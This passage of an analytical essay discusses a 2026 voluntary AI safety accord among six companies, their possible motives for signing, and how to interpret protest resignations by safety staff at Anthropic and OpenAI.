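In December, the White House set deadlines for the accord. The six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Audits cost far less than a long delay in releasing a model. Because all six made the same promise, none falls behind the others by keeping it. Developers outside the accord, including Moonshot, have no such obligation.

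Companies may also have signed to influence the law. Early in September, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI had called recent incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). A company that expects regulation may prefer a voluntary national agreement to stricter rules that differ between states. That motive would fit the accord's modest demands at least as well as fear of an unlikely disaster does.

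### Criticism from departing staff

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

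OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The August pause supports its claim about slowing down, but one pause does not show how the company treats safety concerns when no accident has occurred. In August, before Coxon resigned, Anthropic had argued that its commitment to developing AI safely had not changed. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's warning, though his own worry was about future systems.

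Neither resignation suggests that the companies were spending too much on preventing catastrophes. But people who leave in protest are a selected group too, since an employee who thought safety spending was excessive would have less reason to warn the public. Those who leave may also be judging the spending by the social benchmark while executives use the private one.

Some departures are even harder to interpret. Axios lists four other senior people who had recently left OpenAI by August, including its heads of ethics and of safety systems, but does not say why they left. Counting all of them as critics would exaggerate the evidence of neglect.

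Resignations can also change later decisions. In October, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). If employees followed his advice, the groups that approve new models would lose some of the members most likely to object. But if Freedman is right that OpenAI's pause prevented further departures, a credible threat to resign may make a company more cautious than an actual resignation would.
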